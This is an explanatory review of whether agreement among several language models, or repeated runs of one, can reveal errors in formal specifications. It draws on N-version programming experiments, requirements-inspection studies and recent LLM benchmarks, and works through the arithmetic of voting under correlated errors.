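# Consensus among language models in writing specifications: the evidence that it reduces errors

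## What specification errors are and how agreement could reveal them

A specification is a statement, in ordinary language or in logic, of what a system must and must not do. It may be one sentence in a requirements document or a long mathematical description of how machines in a network exchange messages. The intent is what the people who want the system mean by the specification. A specification error is a mismatch between the specification and that intent.

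Specification errors matter because other checks rely on the specification. A tool can prove that a program meets its specification on every possible input, but if the specification is wrong, the program is wrong too. The problem is more pressing now that language models write both programs and specifications, often faster than anyone can review them. One proposed remedy is to have several models, or several runs of one model, write or check the same specification, and to trust only what they agree on. How well this works depends largely on how much their mistakes differ.

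### A small specification, right and wrong

One task in HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python exercises, is to take a list of numbers a and return the largest index i where a[i] is less than a[i−1], or −1 if there is none. Indices start at 0, so the right answer for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] is 1, because the only drop is from 6 to 0 and the 0 is at index 1. For [1, 2, 3], which never drops, the right answer is −1. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this task in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* to show how a translation into logic can go wrong.

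Formalization is the translation of a text into logic that a machine can check, and the word also covers the resulting formula. Let r stand for the program's result, and let drop(i) mean that i is a position in the list, from 1 upward, with a[i] < a[i−1]. Here are three candidate formalizations, which differ only in their treatment of −1:

- Correct: (drop(r), and i ≤ r for every i with drop(i)) or (r = −1, and no i has drop(i)).
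- Too weak: (drop(r), and i ≤ r for every i with drop(i)) or r = −1.
- Too strong: drop(r), and i ≤ r for every i with drop(i).

A specification is too weak when it allows unintended behaviour. The too-weak formula lets a program answer −1 for any input, even [6, 0, 1, 2, 3]. A specification is too strong when it rejects intended behaviour, as the too-strong formula rejects the answer −1 for [1, 2, 3]. The literature has no settled names for these faults. Dai and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it is not too weak and "complete" if it is not too strong, whereas Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses these terms the other way round.

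### Why a proof cannot settle the matter

A verifier checks a program against a formula, without access to the sentence the formula came from or the intent behind it. A program that ignores its input and always returns −1 satisfies the too-weak formula on every list, so the proof succeeds. The proof also succeeds for a more plausible mutant, a faulty program used to test whether a specification rejects wrong behaviour. This mutant scans the list backwards for a drop but stops before position 1. On [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], it returns −1 instead of 1, which the too-weak formula allows.

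*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting specification that requires only increasing order, which a program can meet by returning an empty list. The paper's test set includes 182 program contracts that deliberately differ in meaning from their English descriptions. They are written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and all 182 pass verification. This is not a measured failure rate, because the designers of the original collection required the faulty versions to verify, but it does show that a successful proof implies little about whether a specification matches the intent.

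With the too-strong formula, the proof fails even for a correct program, because the formula requires a drop that does not exist in [1, 2, 3]. But a failed proof is hard to interpret, because the program or the specification may be wrong, or the proof may be beyond the verifier's ability. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a correct C function that counts the cells in a growing diamond pattern. The problem text defines the pattern recursively, so GPT-5.5 wrote a recursive specification, and the verifier could not complete the induction needed for the proof. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the code's closed formula, and the verifier completed the proof immediately.

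A specification that is too strong can also pass verification. Suppose it includes a precondition (an assumption about the inputs) that the list contains at least one drop. The verifier then never checks [1, 2, 3], and the proof succeeds for all remaining lists.

Tests can expose some of these errors, but someone has to supply the right answers. Lahiri argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. Human review is also fallible. Lahiri cites a Dafny specification for finding the common elements of two lists that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", although an empty list always satisfied it. Agreement is appealing largely because it can be checked without anyone supplying the right answers. If two separate attempts to formalize a text arrive at the same meaning, that is some evidence that the meaning is correct. If they differ, at least one has departed from the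 intent or the text is ambiguous.

### How an ensemble reaches a verdict

An ensemble is a set of outputs for one task, combined by a fixed rule. Counting votes on formalizations requires knowing which of them agree, and comparing their text is not enough. For example, the formula "r = −1 or drop(r); and i ≤ r for every i with drop(i)" looks different from the correct formalization but means the same. If r is −1, no position can be at or below it, so the second condition holds only when the list has no drops.

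A solver is a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true together, so it can check whether two formulas mean the same thing. It searches for a list and a result that satisfy one formula and violate the other. If it proves that none exists, the formulas are equivalent. If it finds one, they differ. For example, the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] with the result −1 satisfies the too-weak formula but violates the correct one. The solver may also run out of time, which can leave two equivalent specifications unmatched.

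These comparisons sort the candidates into equivalence classes, which are groups of specifications that the solver has shown to mean the same thing. A plurality vote chooses the largest class, even if it holds less than half of the candidates. A majority vote requires more than half, and unanimity requires all of them. If too few members agree to satisfy the rule, the ensemble abstains, which means it accepts no candidate. Stricter rules therefore tend to lower coverage, the share of tasks for which a method accepts at least one specification.

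Whether a vote accepts an error can depend on the voting rule. Dai and colleagues had the model Qwen3.6-Flash formalize the list task 30 times. The largest equivalence class held eight candidates, all of which wrongly allowed −1 when a drop exists, while the correct class held five. A plurality vote accepts this error, but a majority vote abstains because eight candidates are only 27% of the total. The eight matching mistakes look like a shared error, meaning one that several members make together more often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

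Those 30 candidates came from repeated sampling, an ensemble of several runs of one model. A cross-model ensemble combines different language models. Repeated sampling can filter out errors that occur in only one run, but all the runs share the same training and may repeat any misreading it produced. Different models are more likely to make different mistakes, but *FCP* (2026), a proposal for checking model-written artifacts, reports correlated errors across models that formalize the same text.

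It is also unclear how much two readers of the same text should be expected to agree. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, studied numerical eligibility rules from 96 clinical trials. One model wrote a specification from the text, another separately wrote a program from it, and Dafny's verifier checked whether the two matched. When GPT-4.1-mini filled both roles, the readings agreed on 59.3% of the documents that allowed a comparison. GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini agreed with each other on 34.4%.

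These results do not establish that mixing models lowers agreement by 25 points, because Maji did not pair either of the newer models with itself, and the two roles had different instructions, one literal and one interpretive. Swapping roles alone can change agreement substantially. GPT-4.1-mini and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano agreed on 53.0% of documents when the stronger model wrote the program, but on 14.3% when it wrote the specification. The study also had no correct answers for comparison, so its agreement rates do not measure accuracy.

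In an earlier version of the same protocol, the two members did not work independently. Both received an identical list of facts already extracted from the trial text, and their outputs matched at the first attempt in 50 of 52 documents. This agreement is almost no evidence that the outputs reflected the text correctly, because the shared list left the members little to disagree about.

### How often a single model errs

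An ensemble's potential gains depend first on the quality of its members. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, all with thinking mode off, on specifications for C programs. Each model received a programming-contest problem and a program, and wrote a specification in ACSL, an annotation language for C. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong answers by human contestants. These are more revealing because a specification that matches the problem text should make verification fail on a wrong program. Verification can also fail for reasons other than an error in the program, so the researchers ran each specification on up to 40 test cases to see which results it allowed.

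Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a well-formed specification consistent with the problem (26.0% with GPT-5.5, 24.6% with GPT-5.4-mini and 24.3% with DeepSeek-v4-pro). Some of the other specifications had invalid syntax, and a parser can remove these before any vote. Among well-formed specifications, 45% were correct for GPT-5.4-mini, 43% for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 32% for GPT-5.5. The figure for GPT-5.5 may be too low, because the automatic tests could not classify 303 of its 727 well-formed specifications, many of which were elaborate.

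In 185 cases, about 11% of the well-formed specifications, the incorrect program passed verification. Some of these specifications were merely too weak, but in 111 cases the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification, an outcome Wang and colleagues call "misled". This kind of error is a problem for an ensemble because, if all its members see the same faulty program, they are exposed to the same source of error, whichever company trained them.

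The reported rates are lower still for TLA+, a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight models, including versions of DeepSeek R1, Llama 3 and Qwen3, and five proprietary models on 26 specifications. Under the most successful of four prompting methods, 8.6% of the open-weight models' outputs passed the model checker, a program that explores every state a specification can reach. The study used only one of these methods on the proprietary models, a prompt with three worked examples. GPT-5 passed on 7 of the 26 specifications, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 3 each, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o on 1 each.

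These numbers do not translate directly into rates of specification error. The open-weight models scored zero under the other three prompting methods, but the researchers attribute at least 97% of those failures to infrastructure problems, such as modules that the checker could not find. In a follow-up, *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 was correct on 16% of 100 specifications, Gemini-2.5-pro on 10% and GPT-5 on 4%. However, 64% of the three models' failures were well-formed modules whose names did not match those in the checker's configuration, and supplying the names raised the best rate from 16% to 26%. A wrong name is a defect for anyone who wants to run the file, but it need not reflect a misunderstanding of the system. A pass can also be weak evidence of correctness. Of the 30 outputs that passed, nine never left their initial state, and nine others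 checked only that variables had values of the right type.

A prover's limits can also make correct specifications count as failures. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for the HumanEval tasks in Rocq, a proof assistant. Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded on 28% of them, and GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus on about 15% each. But even with specifications that human experts had written and reviewed, the same prover could show that they accepted all the correct test cases for only 30% of the tasks. A score of 28% may therefore be close to the highest the test allows.

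Agents that write specifications for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, have done much better. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which grades specifications by running them against tests, the strongest agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro and solved 77.8% of 581 tasks, while other frontier models solved between 51.1% and 57.8%. A member's accuracy, which greatly affects how much agreement is worth, might therefore be anywhere from well under a third to nearly four fifths, depending on the model, the language and the grading method.

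### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that three members answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a specification matches a text, and that each errs 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two members err or if all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

If three models each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote roughly halves the error rate, to 10.4%. With five such models, it falls to 5.8%. But voting amplifies whatever tendency the models already have, so if each of three models errs 70% of the time, the majority is wrong 78.4% of the time.

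Now suppose that half of each member's errors come from one common cause, for example a misleading phrase in the text. With probability 0.1 the cause is present and all three members err. In the other 90% of cases each member errs independently with probability 1/9, which keeps the individual error rate at 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The majority is then wrong with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × [3 × (1/9)² × (8/9) + (1/9)³] ≈ 0.131

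or about 13%. Additional members now help very little. Five of them reduce the figure to 11%, and no number of members can bring it below 10%.

A common cause of error reduces the reliability of unanimous verdicts more than that of majority verdicts. When the three members err independently, they are unanimous in 52% of cases, and about 1.5% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong. With the common cause, they are unanimous in 73% of cases, and about 14% of those verdicts are wrong. An observer who saw only the votes would see more consensus and might well trust it more, although a unanimous verdict is then about nine times as likely to be wrong.

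### What agreement between two specifications is worth

Writing a specification differs from answering yes or no, because there are many ways to be wrong. Two members can both err and still disagree, and their disagreement serves as a warning. Let a be the accuracy of each member, meaning the probability that it writes a correct specification, and let c be the probability that two wrong specifications mean the same. Two members can agree because both are correct, which has probability a², or because both are wrong in the same way, which has probability (1 − a)²c. A correct specification and a wrong one never agree. The share of agreeing pairs that are correct is therefore

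a² / (a² + (1 − a)²c)

A c of 0.25 is realistic for repeated sampling, since Dai and colleagues measured about 25% on one set of tasks and 10% on a harder one. With this c and a = 0.8, the share is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.01), or about 98%. With a = 0.3, it is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.1225), or about 42%.

| Accuracy of each member (a) | Pairs that agree, c = 0.25 | Agreeing pairs that are correct, c = 0.10 | Same, c = 0.25 | Same, c = 0.50 |
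|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 91% | 80% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

The value of c matters a great deal for weak members, which need the most help, and hardly at all for accurate ones. With c = 0.25, agreeing pairs are right more often than wrong only if the members' accuracy, a, exceeds one third. Agreement improves on a single unchecked specification whenever a exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 0.2 in this case. As a rough illustration, with the accuracies of 32% to 45% that Wang and colleagues found among well-formed C specifications, between 47% and 73% of agreeing pairs would be correct, compared with 98% for the best Verus result. Requiring agreement reduces coverage, since two members with an accuracy of 0.3 agree on only about a fifth of tasks.

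The formula assumes that all correct specifications are equivalent, which fails if a text has two legitimate readings. It also assumes that the members are independent apart from c, so that one member's failure does not make the other's more likely. That is doubtful, because some tasks are harder than others for all members. This uneven difficulty can lower or raise the share of agreements that are correct. In the extreme case, two members always succeed on the same 80% of tasks and always fail on the rest, and the share falls from 98% to 94%. If they instead succeed on the same 30% of tasks, it rises from 42% to 63%.

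The rate of agreement alone does not show how accurate the members are. A rate of 59%, close to what Maji found for two readings by GPT-4.1-mini, would result if members were right 76% of the time and c were 0.25, and nearly every agreed specification would then be correct. The same rate would also result if members were right 10% of the time and c were 0.72, but nearly every agreed specification would then be wrong. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as test cases with known answers or the judgement of the people whose intent the specification is meant to express.

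## Redundant human teams and redundant coding agents

Software engineers relied on agreement between programs long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams separately write a program from the same specification. The programs run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority output as correct. By the mid-1980s, safety-critical systems were using related methods. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself when their outputs differed too much. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways compared the outputs of two programs and switched the signals to red when the outputs differed.

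N-version programming assumes that separately written programs fail independently. If each of two programs fails on one input in a thousand, independence implies that both fail on only one in a million. Some proponents concluded that, because two programs were unlikely to contain the same mistake, engineers could test them by running both on huge numbers of inputs and accepting every matching output, without working out the right answers. Agreement between specifications is attractive for the same reason, but the reasoning is easier to test on programs, because researchers can compare the programs' outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

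### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson ran such a test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification of an anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points, evaluates 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

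The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Each run produced 241 outputs, and a single difference from the reference program counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post comparing this experiment with a recent repetition, calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

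All the common faults that the first analysis found involved programs from both universities, so teaching at a single university does not explain the overlap. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 of the million inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936. Both failed on 325 of the same inputs, compared with about two expected if their failures had been independent (2,297 × 936 / 1,000,000).

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one point was 0 degrees, forgetting that 180 degrees also gives a line. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not with the limited precision that the experiment required. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the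 four programs, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs.

Knight and Leveson believed that none of the common faults came from the wording of the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They thought some parts of the problem might simply be harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

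A vote among all 27 programs would still have been right every time, because at most eight failed on any one input. But few projects could afford 27 programs, and a vote among three is much more likely to go wrong. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, and they advised against using it where failure could endanger lives until there was more evidence. Proponents objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work.

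### The same specification given to coding agents

The high cost of writing several programs had also held back N-version programming, but language models have removed much of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, systems that let a language model use tools and correct its own work. They gave the 1986 specification, word for word, to 23 models in five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Each model wrote one program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations.

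Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the rest, 12 never delivered the required program, five delivered one that crashed immediately, and four delivered one that gave a wrong answer. The 48 passing programs then ran on a million inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
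| Mean failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', although Shape of Code notes that later studies of human programmers also found much lower error rates than in 1986. The agents' failures still coincided nearly four times as often as they would have if the programs had failed independently. Using different agent systems did not prevent shared failures. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different systems where both failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

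Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for triples. The share that never failed rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of triples. The researchers conclude that voting is useful even when failures are correlated.

Much of the fall in the mean comes from one bad program, which had 10,469 failures. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures, and voting among them would reduce this only to about 123. Voting works well against mistakes that only one member makes.

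Voting did much less against the most common mistake. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, so a program chosen at random has a 37.5% chance of containing the mistake. A group of three fails on all 419 inputs if at least two of its programs contain the mistake, which is true of about 31% of such groups. Voting among three therefore lowers the risk by only about six percentage points. Voting among five would lower it to about 27%. Adding programs reduces the risk slowly because a large minority of them contain the mistake.

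### A wrong circle and an unclear angle

The 419 failures come from two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead computed the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. For example, a circle of radius 2 around (2, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 2.5. If the given radius is 2.2, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle gives the wrong answer.

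The other cause is in the specification. Two further conditions compare an angle with a threshold close to 180 degrees, but according to Ron and colleagues, the text leaves unclear which angle to measure. A programmer can use the interior angle, which is at most 180 degrees, or 360 degrees minus that angle. Both methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the specification requires a comparison function that ignores differences that are small relative to the numbers compared, so the methods can give different answers very close to the threshold. The reference program used the interior angle, while programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the other angle and therefore failed.

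Counting this as a failure assumes that the reference program implements the specification as intended. Knight and Leveson had attributed the very similar cosine mistake to a misunderstanding of numerical analysis rather than to the specification. The same document can therefore look clear to one set of experts and ambiguous to another, and their judgment determines whether a mismatch counts as a programming mistake or a specification error.

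Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors trace back to weaknesses in the specification, but judging by their counts, ambiguity played a small part. The circle requirement was clear enough but easy to program wrongly. The Rust programs failed only on the two circle conditions, and at least two of them failed on 419 of the 429 inputs where more than one program failed. The ambiguous angle can account for at most the other ten.

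### What mixing models gained

An experiment with one specification cannot show how much overlap to expect elsewhere. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-OSS 120B, but none of the largest frontier models. The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard to reveal differences. For each problem, every model wrote five solutions in each of five languages and under each of three prompting styles. The researchers then discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests.

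Reliability here means the share of cases in which a program, or a vote among several, passes every test. It rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three voters and 0.91 with five. Since good members make any ensemble look good, Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting would have gained if the members' failures had been independent. They then measured what share of this possible gain the votes achieved:

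| Members of the ensemble | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| At least two models | 44% | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% | 37% |
| At least two languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same prompting style | 41% | 42% |
| At least two prompting styles | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models made the largest difference, mixing languages made a smaller one, and mixing prompts made almost none. Cross-model ensembles still achieved less than half of the possible gain. Same-model ensembles had higher absolute reliability (0.94 against 0.91 with five programs), but the researchers attribute this to the initial filtering, which left more solutions from the strongest models.

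The choice of models also mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. Voting among five programs from the weaker models Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B was worse than using a single program. No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the strongest pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Someone who has enough tasks with known answers to identify the best model may therefore do better to use it alone.

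Counting coincident failures can also hide how similar the mistakes are. One problem required programs to work out how values on a grid were connected. The researchers examined 34 partly correct solutions, which failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Two specifications based on the same misunderstanding could likewise differ in meaning, so disagreement does not show that the members reasoned independently.

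Both of these 2026 experiments measured mistakes in programs and took the specification as given. Nogueira and colleagues favoured contest problems because such problems have precise specifications and a single correct behaviour, and they removed six that allowed several valid outputs. The results are therefore evidence about how far models' mistakes overlap, but only indirect evidence about specification errors.

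### When the shared specification is wrong

Voting among programs cannot correct an error in the specification they share. If the missile specification had said "radius" where its writers meant "diameter", 48 programs that implemented it correctly would have agreed on the wrong answers.

In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2026) observed that the correctness issue had shifted from the code to the specification now that language models had made extra versions cheap. Replying under the same title, Thomas (2026) suspected that several models might share weaknesses, much as people taught in similar ways make similar errors, and hoped for more research before anyone called the method adequate for safety applications.

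In *Jas*, Hickey (2026) describes a project that used redundant programs to improve a specification. Hickey built five versions of a drawing application with AI assistance, in about 120 evening hours, from one specification of some 23,000 lines. Hickey then ran the versions side by side and investigated the differences, some of which came from gaps in the specification.

One gap concerned colours mixed from cyan, magenta, yellow and black. When black is at 100%, the result is black whatever the other three values are. Three of the four desktop versions then reset those values to zero, so a user who lowered black again had lost the original colour. The fourth kept them. A majority vote would have chosen the reset, but Hickey judged that users would want their colour back and changed the specification to require keeping the values.

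Most such gaps appeared as soon as a second version could be compared with the first. A third revealed some subtler ones, and further versions mainly helped catch old problems that returned. This is one developer's account of one project, and it cannot show how many errors all five versions shared. The versions were also less independent than those of 1986, because they used a common interpreter for the specification or translations of it. The comparisons also took effort, since Hickey spent much of the time testing by hand.

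### Many inspectors for one requirements document

Redundancy can also be used to check the document. Martin and Tsai (1990), in *N-Fold Inspection*, had several independent teams inspect the same requirements document and combined their findings. The 22-page document described a railway traffic control system and contained 99 planted specification errors, which the literature on inspection calls faults. The inspectors were final-year students in teams of three, and each team had six hours.

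Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992), in *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, repeated the experiment with nine teams. On average, one team found 35.1% of the planted errors, while all nine together found 77.8%. Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi report these figures in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*. They note that the detailed data from the 1990 experiment were unavailable but reportedly gave the same result. They also ran six experiments with shorter documents, some with first-year students.

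| Document and inspectors | Found by one team | Found by all teams |
|---|---|---|
| Railway control, final-year students | 35.1% | 77.8% (9 teams) |
| Costume shop, final-year students | 38.9% | 83.3% (7 teams) |
| Missile launcher, final-year students | 36.0% | 76.4% (8 teams) |
| Missile launcher, first-year students | 20.1% | 58.8% (7 teams) |
| Costume shop, first-year students | 22.9% | 62.1% (8 teams) |

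These gains are much larger than those from voting among programs, partly because the results are combined differently. Inspectors pool their findings, so an error counts as found even if only one team notices it. In one of the costume-shop experiments, no error was noticed by all seven teams and most were noticed by fewer than half, so a majority vote would have discarded most of the errors they found.

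Pooling also adds every false alarm to the list, and someone has to judge each one. The experiments do not show how much work this adds. Kantorowitz and colleagues counted only the errors they had planted and ignored everything else the teams reported.

The teams also tended to miss the same errors. If each team had a 35% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, nine teams would together find 98% of the errors (1 − 0.65⁹), but they found 78%. *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) attributes the shortfall to the students' similar training and shared inspection method.

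But the shortfall could arise even among teams that work independently, because some errors are harder to find than others. Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted a simple model to their results. For final-year students, it assumes that every team misses the same fifth of the errors, and that a team's chance of finding each of the others falls steadily from 90% for the easiest to zero for the hardest. Nine independent teams would then find about 71% of the errors, which is less than the real teams found. In this model, no number of teams can find more than 80% of the errors if they are made up of final-year students, or more than 60% if they are made up of first-year students. Finding the rest requires inspectors who know more or search differently.

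The 2025 study tested the effects of varying inspectors' techniques and their majors. In it, 23 Ohio State University students with various majors inspected twelve specifications with naturally occurring errors. Some students worked through a checklist, while others built a model of the specified system, ran it through tool-generated scenarios and looked for wrong behaviour. Teams that used both techniques found more errors than teams that used only one, but mixing majors made no significant difference.

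Nogueira and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered most and prompting hardly at all, which seems to conflict with this result. However, they prompted the models only for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution. None of the prompts prescribed a different procedure for finding errors, as the two inspection techniques did. Language models may still benefit from more substantial differences in method.

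Inspectors can find errors in a shared specification by comparing it with something outside it. In the 2025 study they used a separate statement of the stakeholders' requirements, and in other cases they may use their own knowledge of the field. Someone can then correct the specification before the errors reach a program.

Another early approach was to write the specification more than once. Knight and Leveson describe a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that began with two independent specifications in a formal language. The team checked mathematically whether the two were consistent and repaired the errors they found before anyone wrote the programs. Kelly and Avizienis ran an experiment with three specifications in three different languages, but one person had written all three, so Knight and Leveson considered them independent only in their syntax.

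## Several models and human experts writing the same specifications

Having people write a specification twice, as Ramamoorthy and colleagues did, takes a lot of expert time. SECEQ Research proposes having language models write the specifications instead. Its method, Specification Consensus, is the most direct application of the idea that agreement between models can reveal specification errors.

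### Specification Consensus

*LLM-as-Specification-Judge* (2025) applies the method to cryptographic standards, the public documents that define how to encrypt, sign or hash data. These documents are informal, so someone has to formalize them before anyone can prove that a program follows them. In Specification Consensus, several models each formalize the same standard in a proof assistant such as F* or Rocq, which then checks proofs that the specifications are equivalent. For n specifications, n − 1 proofs are enough, because if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. A program that is correct against one specification is then correct against all of them.

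In verified cryptography, the human-written specification belongs to the trusted computing base, meaning the parts of a system that have to be right because nothing else checks them. Writing several specifications adds a check, because a mistake such as a mistyped constant makes the equivalence proof fail unless every model makes the same one. Engineers no longer have to trust one text, but they have to trust that the models share no error. That trust may be hard to justify for a function as widely published as SHA-256, since several models could reproduce the same familiar code instead of following the standard.

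The public description of the work lists an evaluation on the hash function SHA-256, the cipher AES-128 and ML-KEM, a newer key-exchange algorithm that should resist quantum computers. It gives no results, so evidence on whether the method works has to come from related experiments. Cryptography is also a favourable case, because standards bodies publish test inputs with correct outputs for all three algorithms. Those tests can expose an error that every model makes, but most specifications have no official answers to check against.

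### The same rule applied to hardware designs

A similar rule has had a proper test on hardware designs, which are closer to programs than to specifications. Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NoTB*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 Coder each write five designs for every task in a benchmark. A commercial tool then sorted the 20 designs into equivalence classes by proving which of them always produce the same outputs. For each task, the researchers took the largest class and counted how many of the four models had contributed to it. They used the benchmark's own tests only to grade the result. The published totals for the 70 tasks that they could evaluate break down as follows:

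| Models represented in the largest class | Tasks | Largest class correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 1 | 36 | 15 |

Accepting the largest class every time gives 44 correct designs out of 70, or 63%. Requiring all four models to agree raises this to 95% but lowers coverage to 27%, or 19 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 75% and 99%. On one task, all four models produced provably equivalent designs that were wrong, so models from different companies can share an error even under the strictest rule.

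Proving equivalence made a large difference. When Alvanaki and colleagues grouped the same designs by their behaviour on model-written tests instead of by proof, the share of correct designs under the four-model rule ranged from 43% to 84%, depending on which model wrote the tests. On one task, Claude's tests missed the behaviour that separated four faulty designs from 16 correct ones, so all 20 were put in one class. The proofs also required the most resources. The models' output for the whole benchmark cost about $15, but the tool made 13,133 comparisons and took a median of 16 minutes per task.

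The experiment does not isolate the benefit of mixing models, because a class that includes all four models also tends to be large, and the researchers did not apply the rule to 20 designs from a single model. No one model was essential, since with any one of the four removed, unanimity among the other three was right 90% to 100% of the time, at about the same coverage.

### Six models and human experts on 164 problems

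Yang and colleagues come closer to testing Specification Consensus, because they compared actual specifications. Six models each wrote one Rocq specification for each of the 164 HumanEval tasks, and human experts did the same. The models saw the task description and a correct Python program, which gave them more information than the text of a standard would.

A specification counted as valid if it passed two checks. In the first, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had to prove that the specification accepted every correct test case, about 756 per task. In the second, Gemini had to fail to prove that the specification accepted any of ten wrong outputs. Every model-written specification that passed the first check also passed the second. This may mean that the specifications were precise, but Gemini could also have missed proofs that they accepted wrong outputs, so a valid specification may still contain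 an error.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote 46 valid specifications, GPT-5 wrote 25 and Claude 4.5 Opus wrote 24. The older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote seven, three and two. The three strongest models often succeeded on different tasks:

| Pair of models | Both valid | Both valid, if successes were independent | At least one valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 | 18 | 7 | 53 |
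| Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude 4.5 Opus | 20 | 7 | 50 |
| GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus | 8 | 4 | 41 |

The results for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus show how much the rule for combining outputs matters. If a reliable checker can pick out the valid specifications, the two models together solve 25 + 24 − 8 = 41 tasks, a quarter of the benchmark. If both models have to succeed, the total falls to eight tasks, or 5%. A consensus rule would solve at most these eight, because the count includes every task both models solved, whether or not their two specifications were provably equivalent.

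The pool does better only because it has a checker, which in this experiment relied on hundreds of correct answers from a trusted program. Selecting by agreement doesn't require those answers, but it discards most of the good specifications along with the bad ones.

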